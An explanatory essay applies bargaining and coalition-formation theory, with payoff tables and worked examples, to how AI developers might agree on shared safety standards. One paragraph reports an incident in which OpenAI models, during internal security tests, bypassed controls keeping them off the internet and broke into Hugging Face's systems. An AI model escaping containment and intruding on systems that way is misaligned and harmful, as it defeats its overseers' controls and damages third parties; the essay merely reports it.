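# Bargaining and coalition formation among AI developers over shared safety standards

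## What would AI developers be bargaining over?

A shared safety standard is a rule that several AI developers agree to follow about what precautions to take before training or releasing a powerful model. The developers are the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. They compete for the same customers, researchers and chips. Many of their leaders also think the technology could cause a catastrophe, which would harm the company that built it along with everyone else. Each developer could therefore gain from a rule that restrains all of them, but could gain more by ignoring the rule while the others followed it.

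Two branches of economics cover agreements of this kind. Bargaining theory is about how parties who can all gain from a deal settle its terms. Coalition theory is about which parties join when none can be forced to. Economists developed both theories for other cases, including cartels and environmental treaties.

### The terms of a standard

A usable standard must first specify a safety threshold, the capability that triggers safeguards. A general promise to be careful leaves developers little to bargain over. OpenAI already has a threshold in its own safety policy, which defines a "critical" tier of risk at which the company has pledged to pause development until it can build better controls, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A shared standard would set the same threshold for every developer.

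The trigger could also be an amount of risk. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed capping the existential risk that each developer may run per month, for example at 1 percent, with outside assessors judging the risk. The economist Li Gan (2026) takes up the idea in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The level of the cap matters because the risk accumulates across developers and months. If three developers each ran a 1 percent risk per month for 18 months, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe would be about 42 percent.

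Developers would also bargain over the safeguards themselves. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) counts four things as part of responsible development: testing a system's safety and security while building it, assessing its social impact before release, being willing to delay the release, and being willing to abandon the project. These take time and money, and probably more for some developers than for others. A developer with a large safety staff may already have most of them in place, while a smaller rival could need months to catch up. Both might want a shared list of safeguards but disagree about what it should include.

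Developers would also be bargaining over who does the testing, which could be the developer itself, a government body or a hired auditor. The signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have agreed to use hired auditors, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Askell and colleagues pointed out that even people who know a system well may be unable to measure how dangerous it is, so much of what a rule means in practice will depend on who applies it.

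The standard must also specify whether developers have to stop work. Requiring them to hold back a release is much milder than requiring them to hold back training, because a developer barred from selling its new model can still use it and keep improving it.

### Why agreement is hard

Askell and colleagues, writing from OpenAI, gave an early statement of the difficulty, describing responsible development as a collective action problem. All developers would be better off if they all cooperated, but each believes that its own interest lies in not cooperating. Suppose one developer spends less on safety to move faster. Its rivals now expect to finish lower in the race, so they cut their own safety spending. They all end up in roughly the places they would have held anyway, but with more dangerous systems. The argument assumes that finishing first is worth a fair amount, and Askell and colleagues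 acknowledged that it might not be. By cooperation, they meant keeping up safety precautions while still competing on everything else.

The smallest example has two developers, A and B, and one rule, which each either keeps or breaks. In game theory, the people or groups making the choices are called players, so A and B are the players here. The numbers in each cell are their payoffs, with A's first. A payoff measures how good an outcome is for a player. For instance, A's payoff is 4 if it keeps training while B waits. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses these payoffs to set out a case for racing that it later rejects.

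| | B keeps the rule | B breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rule** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A breaks the rule** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps the rule, A gets 3 by keeping it and 4 by breaking it. If B breaks the rule, A gets 0 by keeping it and 2 by breaking it. So A breaks the rule whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Each gets 2, although each would get 3 if both kept the rule. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Its only Nash equilibrium (a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only its own choice) is for both to break the rule.

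Suppose the payoffs stay the same, except that a developer that breaks the rule while the other keeps it gets 2 instead of 4. This might be because training past the threshold without safeguards endangers its own business along with everyone else's.

| | B keeps the rule | B breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rule** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A breaks the rule** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

A now does better to keep the rule if B keeps it, but still does better to break it if B breaks it. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. It has two equilibria, one in which both players keep the rule and one in which both break it, and both players prefer the first.

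Askell and colleagues give a simple test for whether A should keep the rule: A multiplies each payoff by its probability, adds up the results for each choice, and keeps the rule if that total is higher. The test needs payoffs that measure how much better one outcome is than another, whereas Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum meant theirs only as a ranking. In the assurance game, A should keep the rule if it thinks the chance that B will do so is above two thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma no probability is high enough, because A does better by breaking the rule even if B is certain to keep it. Assurance is harder with more players. If A has four rivals who decide independently, and a single breach would ruin the deal, A would need to be about 90 percent sure of each rival.

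The remedy depends on which game the developers are in. In an assurance game, good evidence that the others will cooperate may be enough, so inspections and open records could solve most of the problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer with that evidence learns only that it can safely cheat, so the parties need something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty, a law, or the prospect of dealing with each other again. Askell and colleagues observe that anything that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, which is an assurance game, but not the other way round.

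They list five factors that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a quantity in the tables. Trust is the probability that the other developer keeps the rule. Shared upside is the payoff of 3 that each gets when both keep it. Exposure is the payoff of 0 that a developer gets when it keeps the rule alone, and raising that payoff to 1 in the assurance game lowers the trust it needs from two thirds to one half. Advantage is the payoff for breaking the rule while the other keeps it, which fell from 4 to 2. Shared downside is the payoff each gets when both break the rule, and lowering it from 2 to 1 would also lower the trust needed to one half.

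OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the same work, gives examples from other industries. A maker of USB connectors has little to gain by departing from the standard, since its plugs would not fit (low advantage). After the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear industry set up and paid for a private body to evaluate its plants, because a failure at one plant could hurt the whole industry (shared downside).

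### Which game is it?

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement by employees of the leading developers in July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, which means holding capability development to a speed that safety work can match. It says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. The statement has more than 1,200 signatures by Nolan's count. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's AI division, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who made his own call for pacing in September.

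Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) may be right about which game the labs are in, but the statement does not establish it. In both tables above, a developer's worst outcome is to keep the rule alone, so people in either game could have signed the same sentence. The games differ in whether a developer would keep a rule that all its rivals were keeping, and nobody had to answer that question in order to sign.

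The signatories also did not commit their employers to slowing down, and some doubted the idea itself. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather have a plan than panic.

The statement followed an incident in July 2026 that had made the danger easier to picture. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called this a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Nolan describes widespread alarm inside and outside the developers.

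The structure of the game can depend on how dangerous the players think racing is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either race towards superintelligence or pause, where racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. If the states think a catastrophe would be not much worse than losing the race, the only stable outcome is that both race. As they judge it to be worse, the situation can become an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause if the other does. If they judge it to be bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), also about states, makes the stronger claim that a race to superintelligence is already dangerous enough to be a trust dilemma.

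This may not carry over to companies, which answer to investors and can hope that a government will impose the rule for them. If it does, it is discouraging that Roussel and colleagues find players most tempted to race when they are nearly level. Askell and colleagues expected the same of developers.

Developers who trusted each other completely could still disagree about which standard to adopt. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, classifies standard-setting under coordination games, a category that includes the "battle of the sexes". Roussel and colleagues explain this game with two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Either shop is a stable choice, but each friend has a reason to hold out for their own favourite. Two developers are in the same position if both want a common safety test but each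 wants it to be the one it already uses.

### What an outsider gains

With more than two developers, a deal need not include everyone. The developers that agree to follow one shared standard form a coalition, and the rest are outsiders. The coalition's conduct also changes the outsiders' payoffs, an effect economists call an externality. For example, an outsider benefits when it picks up customers while coalition members wait for their safety tests.

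An outsider gains from the others' restraint in two ways, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, put both into one model of two rival developers. Until a disaster happens, developer *i* earns profit at the rate

$$e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}$$

where $A_i$ is its own capability, $A_j$ is its rival's, and $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, with both above zero. The rival's progress lowers the developer's profit, so a slower competitor is worth money. Disaster, meanwhile, ends both developers' profits for good. It becomes possible once the most capable model in the industry passes the safe capability level, meaning the capability that safety work can handle at that date, and it may become more likely as the distance grows. Restraint by others can therefore also make the outsider's future profits more secure. An outsider that trains at full speed while its rivals' caution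 keeps the shared risk down is free riding: it benefits from their restraint without restraining itself.

An outsider does not always gain both profit and safety from the others' restraint. Risk in this model depends only on the leading developer, so if the outsider leads, the others' restraint raises its profit but makes it no safer. An outsider that starts behind gains both for a while, but once it overtakes the coalition, its own progress starts to raise the risk again. Because $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, equal progress by both developers raises both their profits. A joint slowdown therefore lowers their profits and can be worthwhile only because of the risk of disaster.

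*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates that three racing developers would take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months. If only one developer adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. The exact durations deserve little weight because the inputs are assumptions from a scenario. The finding that one developer's restraint does much less than a common rule seems more reliable.

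### Promises over time

The tables assume that developers choose only once, but in practice they would face the same choice with every new model, so promises and patience matter. A commitment is a step that makes a later choice impossible or less attractive, as when a developer deposits money that it will forfeit if it trains past the threshold without safeguards. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff one round later is worth now. At 0.9, a profit of $100 million in the next round is worth $90 million today. A developer with a lower discount factor will care less that its rivals may retaliate later for what it does now.

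Subgame perfection tests whether a threat is credible. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating at any point in the game, including points the players hope never to reach. Suppose coalition members threaten to race forever if anyone breaks the rule, but would prefer to keep pausing after a breach. Their threat is a bluff, so it cannot be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and a rival who understands this has no reason to fear it.

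A theory of this bargaining has to answer three questions. The first is who will join, given that a developer that stays out can still benefit from a safer industry and slower competitors. The second is how strict the standard will be, given that developers may consider only their own losses from a catastrophe, not the public's, and that a weak standard is easier to agree on. The third is whether the standard will last once its members have slowed down and any one of them could take the lead by speeding up.

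## How would alternating offers settle a standard?

Economists have better tools for predicting how strict a standard would be than for predicting who would sign it. In their main model, two parties take turns making offers until one accepts. Ariel Rubinstein solved it in 1982, and *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys his result and the work that followed. The model is easiest to follow when the parties bargain over money, so this section starts there before turning to safety standards.

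### Dividing a sum

Suppose developers A and B would save $100 million by sharing a testing facility, and only have to agree on how to split the saving. A proposes a split. If B accepts, the talks end. If B refuses, B makes a proposal in the next round, which A can accept or refuse, and so on with no deadline. Both developers know the discount factors, $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$, and neither can commit to a final offer.

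Let $x$ be the fraction that A keeps when A proposes, and $y$ the fraction that B keeps when B proposes. If B refuses A's offer, it can get $y$ one round later, which is worth $\delta_B y$ now. A has no reason to offer more than that, and B has no reason to take less. The same goes for A when B proposes. Each offer therefore leaves the other side indifferent between accepting and waiting:

$$1 - x = \delta_B\, y, \qquad 1 - y = \delta_A\, x$$

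Substituting $y = 1 - \delta_A x$ into the left-hand equation gives the first proposer's share:

$$x = \frac{1-\delta_B}{1-\delta_A\delta_B}$$

If A's discount factor is 0.9 and B's is 0.8, A keeps 0.2/0.28, or about 71%, of the $100 million, which leaves B with $29 million. A would still have got about $64 million if B had gone first, so making the first offer is worth only about $7 million to A, and most of its advantage comes from being more patient.

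B accepts the opening offer of $29 million because waiting would be worth exactly the same to it. If A asked for a larger share, B would refuse, and A would get $64 million a round later, worth only $58 million today. Delay would make the deal worth less to both, and both can work out in advance what deal would follow.

It is less obvious that this is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. Perhaps A could get more if both developers simply expected B to give in. Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a short proof that this cannot happen. Let $m_A$ and $M_A$ be the lowest and highest shares that A gets in any equilibrium when A proposes first, and let $m_B$ and $M_B$ be the same for B. B will accept anything above $\delta_B M_B$, because refusing can never bring it more. A can therefore always secure $1-\delta_B M_B$, or as near to it as makes no difference. When B proposes, A can hold out for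 at least $\delta_A m_A$, so $M_B$ is at most $1-\delta_A m_A$. Together these give

$$m_A \;\ge\; 1-\delta_B(1-\delta_A m_A), \qquad\text{so}\qquad m_A \;\ge\; \frac{1-\delta_B}{1-\delta_A\delta_B}$$

Swapping the highs and lows in the same argument shows that $M_A$ is at most this number. A's lowest and highest equilibrium shares are therefore equal, so A has only one possible equilibrium share.

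The prediction is precise, but it depends on the form that losses from delay take. Suppose each round costs a developer a fixed amount, such as lawyers' fees, instead of a fraction of the deal's value. If A's cost per round is even slightly lower than B's, A proposes to keep the whole sum and B accepts. If A's cost is slightly higher, A keeps only an amount equal to B's cost of one round. If the costs are equal, there are many equilibria, and some involve delay when the costs are small. Proportional discounting seems to describe developers better, because the timing of a deal matters far more to them than the cost of negotiating it.

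### A strictness level instead of a sum

Suppose the two developers are bargaining over a shared standard. Let $s$ be its strictness, running from 0, which is B's favourite, to 1, which is A's favourite. Levels outside this range do not matter, because both developers would prefer to move back inside it. If A's benefit rises and B's falls in proportion to $s$, the algebra is the same as before. With discount factors of 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B, A proposes a standard of 0.71 and B accepts.

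The standard depends on who makes the first offer, which looks arbitrary, but this effect fades as the rounds get shorter. In the table, each developer's patience per month stays fixed while the frequency of offers varies.

| Time between offers | Strictness if A proposes first | Strictness if B proposes first |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Half a month | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| A tenth of a month | 0.68 | 0.68 |

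The strictness approaches a limit of $\rho_B/(\rho_A+\rho_B)$, or about 0.68 here. The discount rates $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ measure each developer's impatience, and each discount factor equals $e^{-\rho}$. If the two rates were swapped, so that the developer wanting the strict standard were the more impatient one, the standard would settle at about 0.32.

This limit is a version of the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 without modelling offers at all. His solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over what they get if they fail to agree:

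$$(u_A - q_A)(u_B - q_B)$$

Here $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the values of the deal to A and B, and $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the values of failing to agree. The link with alternating offers is simplest when both developers are equally patient and endless disagreement is worth nothing. By the indifference conditions, moving from A's proposal to B's multiplies A's payoff by $\delta$ and divides B's by $\delta$, so the product of the payoffs is the same at both proposals. As the rounds shorten, the two proposals converge on the level between them where the product is highest. If one developer is more patient, its gain gets more weight in the product.

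How each developer's benefit changes along the line also matters. Suppose both are equally patient, but B gets most of what it wants from a small relaxation of A's favourite standard. If B's benefit is $\sqrt{1-s}$, it gets about 71 percent of its maximum at the halfway point. Because B is easier to satisfy, the two settle on a strictness of two thirds instead of one half, which is closer to A's favourite.

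These examples all assume that each developer values the other's favourite standard no more than endless disagreement, which seems too pessimistic if they all fear a catastrophe. Suppose instead that each developer gets half as much from its rival's favourite as from its own. With the original discount factors, A then proposes its own favourite, and B accepts it. If B refused and proposed 0.8 a round later, A would accept, but B would be slightly worse off after discounting. When both sides badly want some standard, the more patient one may get exactly the standard it wants.

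Treating strictness as continuous is a problem in practice, because developers tend to define danger in a few tiers, and a rule either applies at a tier or does not. Binmore and colleagues note that if the parties can only divide a dollar into whole cents, and both have discount factors above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium, because a party loses less than a cent by refusing an offer that is one cent too low. With only five possible levels of strictness, discount factors above 0.75 would be enough. They think this is usually a minor worry, since people tend to measure offers more finely than patience, but it may be a bigger one for safety tiers. Developers could make the steps smaller by also bargaining over other terms, such as deadlines or shares of the testing costs.

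### Leaving the talks, and losing them

A developer can also leave the negotiation for good and follow only its own safety policy. The value of doing so is its outside option. A better outside option does not always bring a better deal, even though it gives the developer less to lose.

Suppose A and B are equally patient, the rounds are very short, and they are dividing 1, so each would get 0.5. If B has an outside option worth 0.4, it still gets 0.5, because it would never leave a deal worth 0.5 for an option worth 0.4, and so A can ignore the threat. A common shortcut, which guarantees B its 0.4 and splits the remaining 0.6 evenly, would wrongly give B 0.7. If the option were worth 0.6, A would have to offer 0.6 and would have no reason to offer more.

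Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested this prediction against the shortcut in *An outside option experiment* (1989) and found that the prediction performed well. But Kahn and Murnighan varied discounting, outside options, the chance of termination and who moved first in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (1993), and their data largely refuted the theory's predictions. Players without an outside option demanded more than predicted. Behaviour still tended to shift in the predicted direction when the conditions changed, so the theory is probably a better guide to what strengthens a bargainer than to the exact terms of an agreement.

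The result also depends on when a party can leave. It assumes that a party leaves only after refusing an offer, which gives the other side a last chance to persuade it to stay. Shaked found that if a party can leave right after the other refuses its offer, there are several equilibria, and "take it or leave it" is a credible threat in only some of them. Talks between developers involve long meetings and many chances to make a better offer, so they look more like the case where the threat is weak.

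Talks can also end when nobody wants them to, for example if a competition authority forbids them, a government imposes its own rule, or a serious accident makes the subject too controversial to discuss. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two reasons to settle, impatience and the fear that talks will break down, and shows that both lead towards the Nash bargaining solution as the pressure to settle becomes very small. When that pressure comes from the risk of breakdown, each $q$ term in the product is what a party gets if the talks collapse.

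This makes a breakdown very different from an outside option. Suppose that if a government ended the talks, B would get 0.4 and A would get nothing. B now gets 0.7, because refusing an offer carries some risk of a collapse that would hurt A more. A developer that expects to do well under a government-imposed rule can therefore push for better terms even if it would never choose to walk out.

Breakdown risk also makes patience less important, because patience doesn't protect either developer from a collapse in the talks. In the earlier example, A's patience gave it a standard of 0.68. If the talks had about a 40 percent chance of collapsing each month, and a collapse left both developers with nothing, the standard would fall to about 0.54.

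### Racing while the talks go on

Rubinstein's model assumes that nothing happens between offers, and of all its assumptions, this one fits AI developers worst. In the model, the parties earn nothing until they agree, and the thing they are dividing stays the same. But developers would keep training models, selling them and hiring each other's researchers throughout the talks.

Some of these problems are easy to fix. Binmore and colleagues consider wage talks during a strike, where the fallback is what each side earns while the strike lasts. For developers, the fallback is what each earns while racing. Take the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, where each developer gets 2 if both break the rule and 3 if both keep it, and suppose these are monthly payoffs that the developers can divide between them. An agreement raises their combined payoff from 4 to 6. With equal patience and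 short rounds, they split the gain equally and each gets 3. Now suppose A is ahead and gets 3 from racing while B gets 1. They still split the gain equally, but A ends up with 4 and B with 2.

So a developer that does well out of the race has bargaining power without making threats, because it can just keep working. The developer most worried about catastrophe is in a weak position, because it gets the least out of each month of racing and has the most to gain from ending it. If it also wants the strict standard, as seems likely, it will have to settle for a weaker one. It might do better to hide how worried it is, but that would be difficult if its leaders publish essays about the risk.

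Developers can also choose how hard to race during the talks, which makes the outcome harder to predict. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, study parties who play a game in every period without an agreement, and find that this can produce multiple equilibria. What A will accept today depends on how it expects B to behave tomorrow if they fail to agree, and more than one expectation can be self-consistent. The same underlying interests could support either a month of mutual restraint or a month of frantic training during the talks, and each would lead to a different standard.

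Some of the other assumptions fit better. There are only a few leading developers, they disagree about how strict the standard should be, and they lose something by delaying. The rigid turn-taking is unrealistic, but this hardly matters if offers can follow one another quickly. The assumption that a deal takes effect exactly as agreed is harder to defend. Rubinstein's game ends when a player accepts an offer, but a developer could sign a standard and then break it.

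### Why talks stall or fail

The developers in Rubinstein's model agree at once, but real negotiators often do not. Political scientists have studied the same puzzle in war, which destroys things the two sides could have divided. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) imagines two parties who can either split $100 or fight over it, where fighting costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is sure it would win, each values fighting at $80, and no split will satisfy both.

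For developers, the equivalent of fighting is to give up on the standard and sprint. Each may know things about its chances that the other does not, such as how capable its unreleased model is. Suppose A can make a single offer to B. If B's hidden model is strong, B gets 0.6 by sprinting and A gets 0.2. If the model is weak, B gets only 0.3. A can offer 0.6, which B will accept either way, and keep 0.4. Or it can offer 0.3, which B will accept only if its model is weak, and keep 0.7. The low offer is better for A on average when A thinks the chance of a strong model is below 60 percent. If that chance is 30 percent, A will make the low offer and the talks will fail 30 percent of the time, even though both would have done better with a deal that gave B 0.7 and A 0.3. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls this kind of choice the risk-return trade-off.

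Fearon's main point is that ignorance alone does not explain a failure to agree, because the parties could tell each other what they know. They don't because each has a reason to mislead. A developer with a weak model would like its rivals to think the model is strong, so they have no reason to believe a bare claim of strength. Fearon shows that if B can announce anything without penalty, A will generally make the same demand whatever B announces.

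A developer with a strong model may not want to prove it either. Fearon gives the example of Japan before its 1904 war with Russia. Japanese leaders had good reason to think their army was better than the Russians believed, but just saying so would not have convinced anyone, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder. A developer that showed its rivals an unreleased model might give away how it works, or frighten them into speeding up. Outside assessors could help if they could confirm a capability without revealing the method behind it.

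A developer that would gain little from a standard loses little by waiting, so delay is some evidence of a low gain when the developer's word alone is not. An exit option can weaken this signal. In *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Wickelgren shows that a seller can end up worse off for being able to break off talks and sell elsewhere. The option limits how well buyers who place a low value on the good can show this by stalling, so buyers who value it highly no longer reliably accept early offers.

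Hidden information explains the early part of a deadlock better than the later part. Powell makes this criticism of theories of war, citing Fearon's observation that after a few years of civil war, each side usually has an accurate idea of the other's strength. Developers can test each other's released models and learn a good deal from people who change jobs. If they had negotiated for two years without agreeing, something other than hidden information would probably be the cause.

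The other explanation is that bargaining power is shifting. Suppose A leads and B is catching up fast. The prize is worth 1 per month forever, or 10 today if both developers have a monthly discount factor of 0.9. Either can break off talks and sprint for the whole prize, which wastes a fifth of its value. A would have a 70 percent chance of winning a sprint today, so sprinting is worth 5.6 to A and 2.4 to B. But next month the odds will be reversed, and from then on B will accept nothing worth less than 5.6.

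B would like to buy A off now. The most it can credibly offer is the whole of this month's value, plus whatever will be left after B has taken its 5.6 next month:

$$1 + 0.9 \times (10 - 5.6) = 4.96$$

That is less than 5.6, so A sprints. Both developers would have preferred a deal that gave A 7 and B 3, but A cannot trust B to honour it once B is ahead. If B's chance of winning rose only to 50 percent, B could offer up to 6.4, and the talks could succeed.

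Powell's general condition for failure is

$$\delta M_B(t+1) - M_B(t) \;>\; V - \left[M_A(t) + M_B(t)\right]$$

where $V$ is the total value at stake and $M_A$ and $M_B$ are what each party can secure by breaking off. The left side is how much the rising party's power grows in one period. The right side is what the parties save by agreeing. In the example, these are 2.64 and 2. No one is misinformed or irrational here, and as Fearon emphasises, the declining party need not fear an attack. It only has to fear the terms it will have to accept later.

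Powell also considers bargaining over something that is itself a source of power, as when states negotiate over a mountain pass. A safety standard could be similar, because a leader that agrees to stop at a threshold while others catch up will be weaker when the parties next revise the rule. Fearon later found that this need not prevent agreement if small concessions shift power only slightly, because the parties can keep adjusting the terms. A large, sudden shift is more likely to prevent agreement. In Powell's version, if a sprint would waste a fifth of the value, failure is certain only if the concession shifts the chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points. An advantage to whoever sprints first can also prevent a deal. With the same waste, patient parties have no stable deal only if that advantage exceeds 25 percentage points.

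How well this argument applies to AI developers depends on whether sprinting can secure a lasting lead. Powell assumes that fighting produces a winner who keeps the prize. But rivals may copy a leading developer's methods within months, in which case sprinting would secure much less and developers would have less reason to break off talks. The argument is stronger if a lead compounds, for instance because the leader's models speed up its own research. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's explanations to states competing to build superintelligence, and puts more weight on the commitment problem. The case is weaker for developers because, unlike states, they cannot use force to stop a rival.

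Fearon suggests one solution: the rising party can limit its own growth in strength, so that the other has less to fear from waiting. For example, a developer that is catching up could agree to give up some of its planned computing power. This works only if the developer cannot easily reverse the decision.

### Three developers or more

Rubinstein's prediction of a single outcome no longer holds when three parties must all agree. Shaked showed this with an example in which three developers take turns proposing how to divide a surplus of 1, and a proposal passes only if both of the others accept. If all three have a discount factor of at least one half, any division can be the outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, including one where the first proposer gets nothing.

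For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and everyone expects B and C to get half each. A goes first and considers keeping 0.2 and offering B and C 0.4 each. But everyone also expects that if A tries this, the group will switch to giving B everything. B would then refuse A's proposal, because getting 1 in the next round is worth 0.9 now, more than the 0.4 A offers. A gets nothing either way, so it may as well propose nothing for itself at the start.

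The switch must also be credible. If C asked for a share instead of following the plan to give B everything, the group would switch again and reward whichever of the other two had less than half under C's proposal. At least one of them always would, because C would have kept part of the total of 1. So nobody gains by deviating at any stage. The plan is even easier to sustain with five developers, where discount factors of 0.25 are enough because a deviator always leaves at least one of the other four with less than a quarter.

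Developers probably wouldn't carry out such an elaborate scheme, but the example shows that when everyone has a veto, rationality and patience do not determine the terms, which can then depend on expectations. An existing safety policy or a published draft might become the standard mainly because everyone expects it to.

One way to get a single prediction is to assume stationary strategies, meaning that each developer makes and accepts the same offers at every comparable point, whatever has happened before. Nobody can then punish a greedy proposal by changing strategy. The three shares must be in the ratio $1:\delta:\delta^2$, which gives about 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 when $\delta = 0.9$, and they approach equal thirds as the developers become more patient.

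Cardona and Ponsatí study similar bargaining over choices along a line, which is closer to bargaining over how strict a standard should be. In *Bargaining one-dimensional social choices*, they find conditions under which a group choosing one feature of a public good has a unique stationary equilibrium. In *Bargaining one-dimensional policies and the efficiency of super majority rules* (2008), they choose the proposer at random and give a formula for the policy that results as impatience vanishes, for every voting rule from simple majority to unanimity. Developers that agreed on a voting rule would therefore have a fairly definite idea of the resulting standard, if they also expected everyone to play stationary strategies.

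Stationarity is a strong assumption. Binmore and colleagues object that it not only keeps strategies simple but also requires players to learn nothing from what they see. If the others expected a party to offer an even split, they must keep expecting it even after that party has demanded 60 percent in every round. Developers remember each other's conduct for a long time, and it would be strange if this didn't affect what they expect in a negotiation.

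Bargaining can have several equilibria even when strategies depend only on the current state of the talks and not on their history. *Inefficient Markov perfect equilibria in multilateral bargaining* shows this for one active party that moves back and forth between several others, playing them off against each other. Some of these equilibria involve wasteful delay, and the longest possible delay grows roughly with the square of the number of parties. A government agency or leading developer that negotiated a standard separately with each company could face this problem.

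Unanimity also lets any one developer hold up the rest, who may prefer to form a smaller coalition without that developer.

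## Which coalitions form when joining cannot be undone?

When one developer holds out, the others decide whether to sign without it based on what each expects the rest to do next. Economists have worked this out most fully for irreversible commitments, where a developer that joins a coalition can never leave it and a developer that commits to staying out can never join. Few real agreements are this rigid, but this case has clear solutions and explains why a developer might want to be the first to refuse.

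### One coalition at a time

*Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division* (Bloch, 1996) models players who form coalitions one after another. Suppose developer A proposes a coalition of A, B and D. B and D answer in turn. If either refuses, the coalition does not form, and whoever refused makes the next proposal. If both accept, the coalition forms, and after that no member can leave and nobody else can join. The next developer in line then proposes a coalition from those who remain, and this continues until every developer is in a coalition, possibly alone. A developer can also propose a coalition of only itself, which commits it to staying out of any other.

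Bloch borrowed turn-taking from Rubinstein's model, but his players bargain only over membership. A fixed rule, such as equal sharing, divides whatever a coalition gains. Each player's payoff depends on all the coalitions that form, so a player choosing its partners has to predict what the remaining players will do.

An older approach avoids this prediction by assuming that if some players break away from an agreement, everyone else will stop contributing. An agreement among all the players then looks stable, because those who broke away would lose so much. Ray and Vohra (2001), in *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, object that the threat is not credible, because carrying it out would also hurt those who made it.

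Bloch's game may have no equilibrium in stationary strategies, even when players predict each other correctly. Suppose A most wants to pair with B, B with C, and C with A. If A and B end up together, C must be refusing B, because B would rather pair with C. C would refuse B only if it expected A to accept C instead. But A would turn C down, because A can have B, which it prefers. Similar arguments rule out every other outcome. Bloch notes that the problem comes from the fixed sharing rule and would disappear if players could bargain freely over the gains.

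Identical developers are easier to analyse, because they care only about the sizes of the coalitions. The first developer picks a coalition size. If it picks three, two others join it. The next developer in line then picks a size, and so on until nobody is left. Bloch shows that this simpler game produces the same coalitions as the full one, provided that coalitions formed earlier get higher payoffs than those formed later. If later coalitions did better, a developer might refuse an early invitation in the hope of joining one.

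### A worked example

Ray and Vohra's 2001 paper has an example about regions that control pollution, which works equally well for safety. Each of $n$ identical developers chooses a level of safety effort $z$. Its effort benefits every developer by $z$, including itself, and costs it $z^2/2$. If $Z$ is the total effort of all the developers, each one receives

$$Z - \tfrac{1}{2}z^2$$

A developer on its own ignores the benefit to others. It maximises $z - z^2/2$ and chooses an effort of 1. A coalition of $s$ developers counts the benefit to all its members, so each member maximises $sz - z^2/2$ and chooses $z = s$. A larger coalition therefore adopts a stricter standard. Its members together produce $s^2$ units of effort, and each member of a coalition of size $s_i$ gets

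$$\sum_j s_j^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}s_i^2$$

where the sum runs over all the coalitions, including coalitions of one.

The next step is to find which coalitions form with one developer, then two, and so on, using each answer to work out the next. This works because a coalition that has already formed adds a fixed amount to everyone else's payoff, so the remaining developers choose as if it did not exist.

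A single developer gets 0.5. Two developers get 1.5 each if they stay apart and 2 each if they sign together, so they sign.

With three developers, the first knows that if it stays out, the other two will sign with each other, and it will get $1 + 4 - 0.5 = 4.5$. If all three sign, each gets $9 - 4.5 = 4.5$. Signing with only one other developer would give it 3. The first developer is therefore indifferent between staying out and having everyone sign. If ties go to the larger coalition, all three sign.

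With four, the first developer has the following options.

| First developer's choice | What the others do | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | The other three sign together | 9.5 |
| Form a pair | The other two form a pair | 6 |
| Form a coalition of three | The last developer is alone | 5.5 |
| Propose that all four sign | They accept | 8 |

It stays out and gets 9.5, while the three that sign get 5.5 each. Had all four signed, each would have received 8.

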